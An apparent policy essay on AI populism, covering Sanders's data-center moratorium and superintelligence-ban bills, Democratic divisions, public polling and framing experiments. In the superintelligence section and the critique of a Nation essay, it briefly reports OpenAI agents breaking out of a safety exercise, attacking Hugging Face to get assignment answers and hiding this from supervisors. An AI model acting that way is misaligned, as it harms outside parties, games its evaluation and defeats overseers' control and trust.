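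The halt would begin on the day the bill became law. Nobody could start or continue building an AI data center, or upgrade an existing one, but finished sites could keep running. A site counts if its owner develops or runs AI models there "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or the equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Inspectors could apply this physical test without finding out what software runs inside. The test could also cover a national laboratory's supercomputer, since the bill makes no exception for one.

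To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that ensure three things:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release. They must be safe and effective, and must not threaten working families' well-being, privacy and civil rights, or the future of humanity.
- Workers share in the economic gains of AI. The laws must include policies to prevent job displacement and to share the companies' wealth with the public.
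- New data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

One of these laws must also expressly end the moratorium, which has no expiry date. Construction now continues if Congress does nothing, but under the bill it would stay stopped until Congress acted, so companies that spend money to prevent regulation would have a reason to lobby for some. This is a clever way to deal with a Congress that fails to act, but it works less well against one captured by industry. No Congress can bind a later one, so a future majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, which are in effect a starting point for negotiation. Sanders would also need the present Congress to pass the moratorium. PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders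 push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

The remedy fits some of his grievances much better than others. A resident worried about noise, water or an electricity bill gets direct relief, and the Department of Energy would have to publish quarterly figures on all of these for every AI data center. A worker whose employer is replacing staff with existing software gets little until Congress passes the further laws. The condition on job displacement is also hard to satisfy if read literally, since almost any useful machine displaces some workers. As for dangerous AI, building fewer data centers would probably slow progress, but companies could still train more capable models in the ones they have.

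Opponents in both parties warned that a halt would give China an advantage, as Fine Day Radio reported in *Progressive lawmakers propose halt to new AI data centers nationwide*. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Inquirer that a halt would impair American competitiveness and risk "rationing access to digital services". The bill addresses the first objection with export controls. The Commerce Department would have to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for large-scale AI in general, to any country without laws comparable to those that would lift the moratorium. This would slow construction in countries that depend on American hardware. But probably no country has comparable laws on wealth-sharing and union labor for data centers, so the ban would hit allies as well as rivals. China also makes its own chips, so the controls would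 slow construction there but not stop it.

### The superintelligence ban

By September 2026 Sanders was giving more weight to the risk of losing control of AI. In the most alarming hacking incident that AI companies had disclosed, over a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a safety exercise. They attacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Sanders's office said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar complained that the most advanced AI was less regulated than the average food truck.

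The two men announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, with endorsements from some employees of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe its main parts:

| Part | What it covers | Duration |
|---|---|---|
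| Ban | Building or deploying a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent |
| Pause | Work on advanced AI, meaning systems whose training takes 10^25 or more computing operations | From the start until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has a full staff and clear rules |
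| Federal approval | Companies that build or sell advanced AI, which would need a charter, would submit plans before development and would need approval before public deployment | After the pause |

The ban depends on what a system can do, and the pause depends on how much computation was used to train it. Each measure partly makes up for a weakness in the other. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until someone has trained it, so a ban on capabilities alone might take effect only once the forbidden system existed. A company can estimate its computation in advance, but the 10^25 threshold is a crude guide to danger because better methods let companies build more capable models with the same computation. The threshold is also not very high by current standards. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that amount.

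The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence during drafting. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and Brockman said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a human at tasks of all kinds. The early wording might therefore have outlawed a product already on sale. The later version requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains, which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence, but it still leaves room for dispute over which humans provide the standard.

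The bill also lists "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Roll Call reported that Casar presented these as grounds for a ban, while the official summary, as Stan describes it, treats self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters because existing models can deceive people in some circumstances, so a strict ban on that ability could cover systems well short of superintelligence.

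The new department would be part of the president's cabinet, with a board of AI experts to advise it. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, and work with the State Department toward an international ban. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The September announcement also threatens companies with a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcibly dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business.

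This remedy addresses the fear of losing control better than the data-center bill does, because it restricts AI systems rather than the data centers that run them. It does less for workers, because an AI model could replace millions of them without exceeding humans in most domains. Once the department had approved such a model, its owners could deploy it and keep the profits.

Sanders's third proposal concerns the profits. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced a bill in June 2026 to give the public half of the largest AI companies. The bill would do this through a one-time tax on their stock, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). This directly addresses the complaint about wealth, but it is in tension with the ban. Once the public owns half of an AI company,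 limits on what the company may build lower the value of the public's shares, so a future government might hesitate to enforce them.

The September bill would also move power from executives to a department under the president. That same week, Trump told the United Nations that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A president who wanted fast AI development would have an incentive to staff the department quickly with friendly officials and write lenient rules, because that would end the pause.

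### Democrats and the left disagree

Ro Khanna, the progressive Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, shares Sanders's complaint about billionaires but at first rejected his remedy. At Stanford he said he wanted to "steer" AI. He proposed a "Singapore model" for data centers, emphasizing renewable energy and efficient water use, and seven principles to prevent "oligarchic capture" of the wealth. Khanna later moved somewhat toward Sanders, telling Axios he supported a pause on construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where he thought companies had forced data centers on communities. He did not say whether he would halt AI development itself.

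Other Democrats with presidential ambitions were more cautious still. Axios asked nearly 20 possible candidates for 2028 whether they supported Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Only one answered directly, and none embraced the proposal. About half, including Kamala Harris and Gavin Newsom, did not respond. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing it: "A pause is fine — but then what?" The data-center bill's list of conditions is at least a partial answer, and so is the department in the September bill. But Emanuel's plan was about permits and the cost of energy infrastructure, so he and Sanders were not really discussing the same problem.

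Their silence does not prove that they oppose the idea. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, guessed that they were waiting for the midterms, and called the party's caution "a big strategic error". Sanders wanted the subject raised in the next presidential campaign and said, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

Moderates could support a much milder bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, pointed out that compliance would be voluntary. Casar answered the case for voluntary commitments by saying that no other industry sets its own risk tolerance in this way. He also acknowledged that some people objected to a mandatory domestic pause without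 an international agreement, the condition Amodei and Hassabis had set. The pause bill directs the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would not depend on one.

The sharpest criticism of Sanders from the left concerns his use of the executives' predictions. An essay in the technology newsletter Disconnect, which first appeared in *The Nation*, supports the data-center moratorium but accuses him of repeating the industry's hype. It argues that tech companies talk about mass unemployment and human extinction because this makes their products seem more powerful than they are, and that such talk draws attention away from harms people already suffer, such as chatbot addiction, deepfakes and encouragement to self-harm. The essay mocks a video in which Sanders interviewed Anthropic's chatbot Claude about privacy and democracy and got answers that confirmed what his questions implied.

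The essay is right that Sanders trusts the executives selectively, treating them as authorities when they predict job losses but as unreliable when they promise new jobs. Its account of the technology is much weaker. It describes chatbots as "autocomplete on steroids" and dismisses existential risks as unreal, but the OpenAI agents had coordinated an attack on another company and tried to hide it from their supervisors. The attack means that loss of control is more than an advertising slogan, though it does not show that AI will destroy humanity. The two sets of harms also do not compete, since a chatbot can encourage a teenager to self-harm whether or not a later system escapes control.

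The essay presents Ocasio-Cortez as the better model because she listens to victims and independent experts. When she introduced her version of the data-center bill, she cited sexual deepfakes of women and children and immigration agents' use of AI to surveil Americans (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Her chief of staff declined to tell Axios what Ocasio-Cortez thought of halting AI development.

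### The people and the elite, left and right

Left-wing and right-wing populists name many of the same billionaires but define the elite differently. For Sanders, people belong to the elite if they own a large share of the industry, and the net worths in his data-center bill identify that group fairly exactly. Hawley, in his 2025 speech, defines the elite by a belief in transhumanism, and Bannon defines it by disloyalty to the nation. The right's version is therefore closer to Mudde's account, in which populists separate the elite from the people on moral grounds. The left also moralizes. Sanders denounces the billionaires' "greed", and Khanna said that tech leaders had told him they "would have been heroic conquerors in a different era". Khanna would not name them, so his anecdote is as hard to check as Hawley's claim about what executives quietly believe.

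Under Sanders's definition, an engineer at an AI company is an employee and can join the side of the people by endorsing his bill. By contrast, Bannon, in his gibe about "folks on the spectrum", and Geoffrey Miller, in attacking AI developers as traitors, treat the same engineer as an enemy, whatever the salary.

Both sides describe the people as workers whom the elite treats as expendable. Ron DeSantis said he did not want Floridians to end up as "road kill" in the AI revolution. Sanders asked at Stanford what people would do with their lives if work were no longer an important part of them, which is close to Hawley's worry about vocation. Casar went further than either in crediting the people with special insight. According to Dahlkamp and Brugger's *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (2026), he urged Democrats to become "AI populists" and stand with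 working people who "know in their gut" that AI will enrich a few billionaires. But he did not claim that only progressives speak for those people, as Müller's test would require.

Left-wing and right-wing populists differ most over whether "the people" includes those in other countries. Hawley's common man is an American and Bannon's loyalties are only to Americans, but Sanders wants "the American people and people throughout the world" to decide the future of AI. This difference extends to policy on China. Bannon wants to isolate China, while Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits on AI with Xi Jinping, including a ban on superintelligence.

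## Does the public hold the views that populists claim for it?

Greg Casar says that working people know in their gut whom AI will enrich, a claim that pollsters can check. Populist speeches usually go further and say that the people reject what the AI billionaires are doing. That combines four claims: people are worried about AI, they distrust the companies that build it, they think the rich will take most of the gains, and they want the restriction the speaker proposes. American polls support the first two well. The best evidence for the third is British, and the fourth is true of some restrictions but unproven for others.

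### Worry about AI

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). The concerned share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and has stayed within two points of 52% since. But among adults under 30, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. The share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

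Answers about speed are more lopsided. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of 5,119 adults told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% said too slowly. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said it was developing "too fast". Between the two polls, AI companies disclosed serious hacking incidents, and some of the industry's own leaders called for a slowdown. Different organizations ran the polls, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that the news made many more people think AI was moving too fast.

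General feelings about AI are less settled. NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters, between 27 February and 3 March, to rate a list of people and institutions from very positive to very negative. Twenty-six percent rated AI positively and 46% negatively, which put it slightly below ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, and slightly above the Democratic Party. In the same poll, 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026).

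Seven months later, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), from the progressive pollster Navigator Research, found an even split, with 46% viewing AI favorably and 45% unfavorably. Part of the difference may come from the format, because NBC offered "neutral" as an answer and 27% chose it. If about three-quarters of them had leaned toward AI when pressed, NBC's result would have looked much like Navigator's. But opinion also seems to move quickly. A month earlier, Navigator had found 42% favorable and 51% unfavorable. Over that month, Republicans went from an even split to 54% favorable and 39% unfavorable. Trump had just hosted technology executives at an AI summit, which may have given his supporters a cue.

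People also expect AI to harm the country more than it harms them personally. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expected a negative effect on society over 20 years and 16% a positive one, but the figures for their own lives were 31% and 23%. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reported a similar pattern in an April Fox News poll. Voters thought AI did more harm than good to privacy, by 63% to 13%, and to job creation, by 56% to 21%, but the negative margin for their daily lives was only 5 points. Populists will therefore meet more agreement when they say that AI is harming the country than when they say it is harming their listeners' own lives.

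AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public is. In 2024 Pew asked similar questions of about 5,400 members of the public and about 1,000 AI experts. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public, and 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24%. This is good evidence for the populist picture of two groups with different prospects. But the experts included academics and others who own no part of an AI company, so they are not the technology elite. They were also about as likely as the public to fear that the government would regulate AI too little.

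### Distrust of the companies and their owners

Most Americans distrust AI companies. In Pew's February survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Johnson (2026) similarly wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters do not trust the companies' leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. But even more people, 67%, lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. This is a problem for politicians such as Hawley and Sanders, who want to move decisions from the companies to the government.

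Hostility to the individual billionaires is harder to establish, because most people do not know who some of them are. In Navigator's October poll, 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman and 83% with Dario Amodei. The minority who knew them tended to dislike them. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are famous and unpopular, with Musk rated 36% favorable and 56% unfavorable, and Zuckerberg 27% and 53%. But Americans knew both men for cars, rockets and social media long before the current debate about AI, so these ratings are weak evidence of attitudes toward AI in particular.

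Musk's ratings also differ by party. Among Republicans, his favorable ratings exceeded his unfavorable ones by 31 points. When Sanders lists Musk's net worth, he is singling out someone whom Democrats dislike but most Republicans view favorably.

### Who gains

The most direct evidence for the third claim comes from a survey of 2,911 British adults in December 2025. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), a report by the research group Diffusion, found that 68% expected AI to benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations" most, while 10% chose working people and the middle class and 22% were unsure. People in the accompanying focus groups gave the same answer unprompted. When asked who would benefit, one participant said, "Not us. Just the billionaires."

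The question offered only two groups of winners and no option for "everyone", which probably raised the figure somewhat. Some of the answers also reflect a view of wealth that has little to do with AI. In the same survey, 62% said that rich people in Britain had succeeded because they were given more opportunities, and 27% said they had worked harder. When asked to choose, 63.5% preferred reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" to encouraging business and engineers to drive growth. Stone recommends the message about billionaires to campaigners for AI rules, because even among voters for Reform UK, the right-wing populist party, 55% preferred it. But the question did not mention AI, so the answers don't show that people want AI rules as a way to restrain billionaires.

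American evidence is less direct. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told The Atlantic (*The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly*, 2026) that many Americans are "not convinced they're going to be the winners", and that they base this on the last 20 years of technology. The polls on jobs fit that account. Still, a person can expect AI both to destroy jobs and to make services cheaper for everybody, so fear for jobs is not quite the belief that Casar attributes to working people.

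### From a poll to a bill

Public support for AI rules in general is very high. Stone asked people to choose between strong laws to make AI companies safe and trust in companies to innovate responsibly, and 85% chose strong laws. The wording made that choice easy, since few people will say they trust companies. But 78% also wanted something more specific, which was for the government to have powers to investigate, audit and if necessary halt risky AI systems. NatCen, a British research institute, asked a plainer question and found 72% in favor of laws on AI.

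Populists need support for particular bills. Take Pew's finding that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and suppose that a senator cites it to show that the people want the data-center moratorium of Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. The senator is assuming four more things:

1. People who think AI is advancing too quickly want someone to slow it down.
2. They want the federal government to do this.
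3. They want the government to do it by stopping the construction of data centers.
4. They would still want this after hearing about the costs and conditions.

The first assumption is reasonable but not certain, because some people may want schools, courts and employers to catch up instead. The second can hold even though 67% lack confidence in the government to regulate AI. At least 30% of adults (63 + 67 − 100), nearly half of those who think AI is moving too fast, also lack that confidence, but distrust of government does not stop people from demanding laws. In Stone's survey, 85% wanted strong laws and 80% did not trust the British government to control AI, so at least 65% held both opinions. According to Stone, people think the government could act but fear that the industry has too much influence over it.

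The inference fails at the third assumption. Pew's question did not mention data centers, and someone who wants AI to go slower might prefer testing, licensing or a limit on the largest models. As for the fourth, support tends to shrink once a question mentions a downside. In March 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict regulation for 33%, and 23% were not sure. That is a clear lead for regulation, but a much smaller one than other polls suggest. The moratorium also has conditions that Napolitan's question left out, such as wealth-sharing and a ban on exporting chips to many allies.

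The 63% therefore justifies a sentence in a speech saying that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. It does not give an estimate of support for the bill. A pollster who wanted one would have to ask something like this:

> A bill in Congress would stop companies from building large new AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and electricity costs. Supporters say this would protect communities and give the country time to make rules. Opponents say it would mean fewer construction jobs and help China. Do you support or oppose the bill, or are you not sure?

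The gap is much smaller for Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on testing advanced AI. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 79% of Republican voters favored government testing, which is close to the bill's main idea. Doubts remain about the poll's sponsor, which has a stake in the result, and about details such as which department should do the testing.

### How united is the public?

Populists need more than a majority, because they say the people have one will. Americans come closest to agreement on the speed of AI. The parties have moved apart on AI companies. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans lacked confidence in the companies, according to Gottfried and colleagues (who count independents with the party they lean toward). By 2026 the figures were 65% and 53%. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI changed even more. The share of Republicans who lacked it fell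 from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The White House changed hands in between, so some of this apparent distrust of government is probably distrust of the other party's president.

People can like AI and still want rules for it. Republicans view AI more favorably than other Americans, yet in Napolitan's poll 48% of them thought limited regulation was the bigger risk, compared with 42% of Democrats.

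Support for regulating AI rose with income and education in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, Britain and China (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*). This complicates the populist picture of humble people against a wealthy elite. In Britain, NatCen found that people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds trusted AI less and were more likely to think it reinforced inequality. Poorer people may thus be more suspicious of AI while richer people are more supportive of regulating it. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared an elite of well-educated, well-paid managers and professionals with everyone else. As a populist would predict, this elite gave somewhat less priority to safety relative to innovation. But contrary to populist expectations, it also had a stronger preference for government authority over company authority.

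Men are more enthusiastic about AI than women. In Stone's survey, 25% of men and 13% of women were excited about AI, and women were more worried about every risk for which Stone compared the sexes, especially risks to children. In another British study, from May 2026, King's College London found fear of AI's effects on jobs and society in every group, though men and employers were more excited about the benefits. The difference doesn't seem to extend to policy, since Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant difference between men and women in support for regulation.

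Using AI makes people more excited about it but not always less worried. Among British people, 31% of those who had used an AI tool were excited about AI's future, compared with 11% of those who had not. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and in Navigator's poll, 35% of those who viewed AI unfavorably used them too. Jasmine Sun's account of AI populism allows for people to use AI and still view it unfavorably.

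Stone tried to identify the differences of opinion behind such averages by sorting the British respondents into six groups based on their concern, excitement, trust, and views on the speed and fairness of AI.

| Group | Share of adults | Concerned about AI | Have used AI | Think the wealthiest gain most | Want strong laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 83% | 31% | 63% | 90% |
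| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 97% | 52% | 88% | 96% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 81% | 82% | 86% | 94% |
| Market Optimists | 16% | 27% | 81% | 52% | 69% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 46% | 83% | 61% | 74% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 62% | 44% | 49% | 73% |

Stone's method cannot show that the "Alarmed Populists" are populists by Mudde's definition, which requires a belief in a virtuous people with a single will. Stone formed the groups from attitudes to AI, and none of those attitudes amounts to that belief. The Alarmed Populists are frightened of AI and think the rich will gain from it, and only 3% trust the government to control it. They disagree about politics, since 28% intended to vote for the left-wing Greens and 25% for Reform. The Pragmatic Sceptics hold almost the same views as them about wealth and strong laws, although the Sceptics are the most educated group and most of them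 use AI.

Every group wants strong laws by a wide margin, including the Market Optimists, most of whom are excited about AI. A politician can fairly say that the British public wants AI regulated, but not that it shares a single view of AI, because concern ranges from 27% to 97% across the groups.

### Where catastrophe ranks

AI safety advocates often worry most about human extinction, and Sanders and Casar's September bill centers on the risk of losing control of AI. It is not clear that the public ranks these risks as highly. Stone's list of fourteen risks did not include extinction. The nearest items were AI taking control of nuclear weapons and AI creating biological weapons.

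The rank of the catastrophic risks, nuclear and biological weapons, depends on which levels of concern one counts. Fake photographs and videos had the largest share of people "extremely" concerned (51%), followed by privacy (36%), children's safety (34%), nuclear weapons (32%) and biological weapons (30%). Both catastrophic risks came ahead of lower wages and the loss of low-paid jobs. Adding people who were "very" concerned puts wages and low-paid jobs ahead of both. A catastrophe seems to worry some people intensely and others not at all: 13% were not at all concerned about nuclear weapons, a larger share than for privacy, children's safety or low-paid jobs. People also find a catastrophe less likely. Only 23% expected AI to take control of nuclear weapons, while 85% expected it to help people make fake pictures.

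Americans polled by Navigator worried most about bad actors using AI for purposes such as cyberattacks (75%) and about a flood of fake content (72%). AI acting autonomously was also among their greatest worries. Warnings about loss of control therefore have an audience, but a politician who says the people demand protection from extinction is relying on polls about other dangers.

### Does distrust of companies explain support for rules?

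Populists tend to assume that people want rules because they distrust the companies. Survey evidence for this is mixed. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation in their seven countries.

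The two studies measured different things. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether "AI requires regulation", a mild statement that even someone who trusts Google can agree with. Bullock and colleagues asked about measures that ranged from slowing AI development to banning advanced systems. Trust in a company may matter more when the proposal is to stop its work. But the surveys also took place more than two years apart and mostly in different countries, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile their findings.

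Both studies found that people who think AI is dangerous want more regulation, and in the seven countries so did people who knew more about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked respondents to choose between pairs of invented policies. Putting safety ahead of innovation made a policy 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, about four times the effect of putting governments rather than companies in charge. People seem to care more about what a rule is for than about taking power from the companies.

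Bullock and colleagues found that Americans who trusted the government were more likely to support restrictions on AI, including bans. If that relationship is causal, populists who persuade people that the AI industry controls the federal government might weaken support for the rules that the government would have to enforce. Lundgren and Tallberg, however, found no such relationship in the countries they studied. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed a 2023 German survey of 1,506 people and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political orientation and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The evidence on trust in all three studies is largely correlational, and only an experiment could show whether attacking billionaires changes anyone's mind about AI.

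### Does the public care enough to vote on it?

People may agree with a pollster's statement about AI without caring much about it, and even voters with firm opinions on AI may choose a candidate for other reasons. Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (late 2025) challenged Democratic strategists who saw AI as a winning issue that could unite blue-collar and white-collar workers. The case for this view is that AI ranks low among voters' concerns. When Stone asked British people what mattered most to them, 29% named the cost of living, 23% immigration, 17% the health service and 11% jobs, while AI was in the low single digits. Voters in NBC's March 2026 poll also put inflation and the cost of living first, tied with threats to democracy. AI was not on NBC's list of nine issues, and only 1% volunteered an issue that wasn't listed. People rarely volunteer an answer when they can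 pick one, so the 1% understates interest in AI, but it offers little evidence of a revolt.

One reply is that AI already affects the issues that decide votes. Participants in Stone's focus groups talked about algorithms that set insurance premiums and reject job applications, and Stone argues that voters encounter AI in these ways without thinking of it as a separate issue. This may well be true, but it helps some proposals more than others. Anger about an insurance premium gives voters a reason to support regulating pricing, but little reason to support a ban on superintelligence.

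The other reply is that salience is rising fast. Sun noticed this in Washington early in 2026, and by October 83% of Americans told Navigator that they were hearing news about AI. On AI, 44% trusted neither party or were unsure whom to trust, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy, which gives ambitious politicians a reason to compete for the issue. But people who hear about AI may not vote on it, and Pew's series shows that overall worry has been flat since 2023. To measure a rise in salience, pollsters would have to include AI in the list of most important issues and repeat the question over several years. Election results are a harder test, because voters who care about AI have to give up something else to vote on it.

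## Does anti-elite language change what people think about AI?

Experiments show that populist wording changes how people judge a politician and explain a problem. Other experiments show that a speech about AI and jobs can change whether people want the government to act. But none of these experiments compares an argument for AI rules with the same argument plus an attack on the technology elite, so the effect of the attack is unknown.

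### What people infer from populist words

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show participants pairs of invented options, such as two politicians, and vary several features of each independently and at random. Across many pairs, the effects of the other features cancel out, so researchers can isolate the effect of one. If participants pick politicians who mention a "corrupt elite" more often than politicians who mention no elite, the mention must have caused the difference.

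Neuner, in *Can (Thin) Populism be manipulated without manipulating Host Ideology?*, used this method on 1,403 Americans in May 2024 and 690 British people in March 2025. Each participant read statements from six pairs of politicians. In the American version, a statement might praise "the people", "the American people" or "honest, hardworking citizens", and might also attack a corrupt elite, out-of-touch bureaucrats or Washington insiders. Participants judged which politician in each pair was more likely to call the political class crooked, to be conservative and to want less immigration.

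In *Populist appeals often signal ideology, even when no policies are mentioned*, Dolan (2025) reports that participants inferred politicians' policy positions from populist phrases that mentioned no policies. Americans tended to assume that a politician who spoke of "the American people" or "hardworking citizens" was conservative. Attacks on a corrupt elite had no consistent effect of this kind on Americans, but they led British participants to expect a tougher line on immigration. About half of the Americans also saw each politician's party, which weakened some of the inferences.

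An AI safety advocate who borrows populist phrases may therefore seem to take sides on other issues too. The risk is probably smaller for Bernie Sanders or Josh Hawley, whose politics most listeners already know. But the phrases in Neuner's experiment attacked political elites, not billionaires or technology companies, so it cannot show what people infer from an attack on Elon Musk. The American participants also came from an online panel, and about 60% were Democrats.

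Neuner measured what participants thought the politicians believed, not whether participants agreed with them. On agreement, Neuner told Dolan that earlier conjoint experiments suggest voters are drawn to populists' policies more than to their talk of people and elites. If that holds for AI, the content of a bill will matter more to voters than attacks on technology elites.

### Asking people whom to blame

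*Speaking populism* (Busby et al., 2025) separated the effect of framing from the effect of the issue. The researchers recruited 18,984 people through an online quiz in The Guardian that began in November 2018. Each participant first chose the national problem that worried them most, from a list that included inequality, immigration and the environment. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to write a few sentences about either which "groups or individuals" were most responsible or which "events or circumstances" were the main cause. Because participants chose the problem before they saw the question, the researchers could compare people who shared a worry but received different prompts.

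An answer counted as populist if it mentioned both a powerful, conspiring elite and a good people. Asking about the groups responsible raised the share of populist answers by 7.2 percentage points, from about 8% to 15%. Without that question, 14.4% of answers about inequality were populist, compared with fewer than 3% for the environment, education and terrorism. The estimated effect was positive for every problem on the list, but the estimates for immigration and terrorism were too uncertain to establish an effect.

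Part of this increase follows almost automatically from the question. People asked to name a guilty group will name one more often, and naming a powerful group was half of what made an answer count as populist. Still, most people who received the question did not write a populist answer, so blaming someone is not enough to make a person talk like a populist.

Ideology also limited the effect. The question made both left and right more populist about the economy, but only the left more populist about the environment and health care, and only the right more populist about immigration and traditional values. AI was not among the issues tested. If AI follows the same pattern, populist talk about AI and wages could affect both sides, while talk about data-center pollution would affect the left and Hawley's talk of human limits would affect the right.

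The sample was large but unrepresentative, because Guardian readers who volunteer for a survey on populism are mostly left-wing and university-educated. The study also measured what people wrote, not which policies they wanted. The theory Busby and colleagues defended predicts that populist framing will change how people talk about an issue without changing their position on it.

### Speeches about "tech tycoons"

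In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured the policy views of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned each person to read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician, or no speech. The optimistic speech promised growth, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, with the benefits "increasingly concentrated in the hands of tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined the two, including the reference to tycoons.

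The table gives the effect of each speech, in percentage points, compared with reading none.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene on AI and automation | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Favors constraints on big tech (only participants who passed an attention check) | +2.4 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
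| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech, which was three paragraphs long, raised that figure to roughly 71%. But it didn't increase support for constraints on big tech any more than the optimistic speech did, and the optimistic speech never mentioned tycoons. Perhaps reading anything about AI makes people slightly more supportive of most policies. The constraints people were asked about were breaking up the largest companies and strengthening rules on privacy and data, and did not include safety testing.

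These results cannot show the effect of the line about tycoons on its own, because the speeches that included it also warned of job losses. They do suggest that the line is not very persuasive, since a pessimistic speech that contained it did not increase support for breaking up or regulating the tycoons' companies.

To test mobilization, Battiston and colleagues put three petitions on Change.org, one to match each speech, and asked participants whether they would sign. Their paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is accurate only for the optimistic and balanced speeches. The pessimistic speech, the one closest to a populist appeal, had no significant effect. About 45% of those who read no speech were willing to sign, but only around 3% of the whole sample did, and the researchers could not trace those signatures back to the speeches.

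The pessimistic speech did not appear to win over the working people populists say they speak for. Among the 1,303 blue-collar participants, it reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by about 5 points, a borderline statistically significant result, and increased willingness to sign the balanced one by 6. Among people over 65, it increased willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by almost 8 points. The researchers examined many subgroups, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

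The speech's effects also faded. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference in policy views between the groups. Voters hear a campaign message many times, so the experiment may understate a campaign's effect. It also took place before AI became prominent in American politics.

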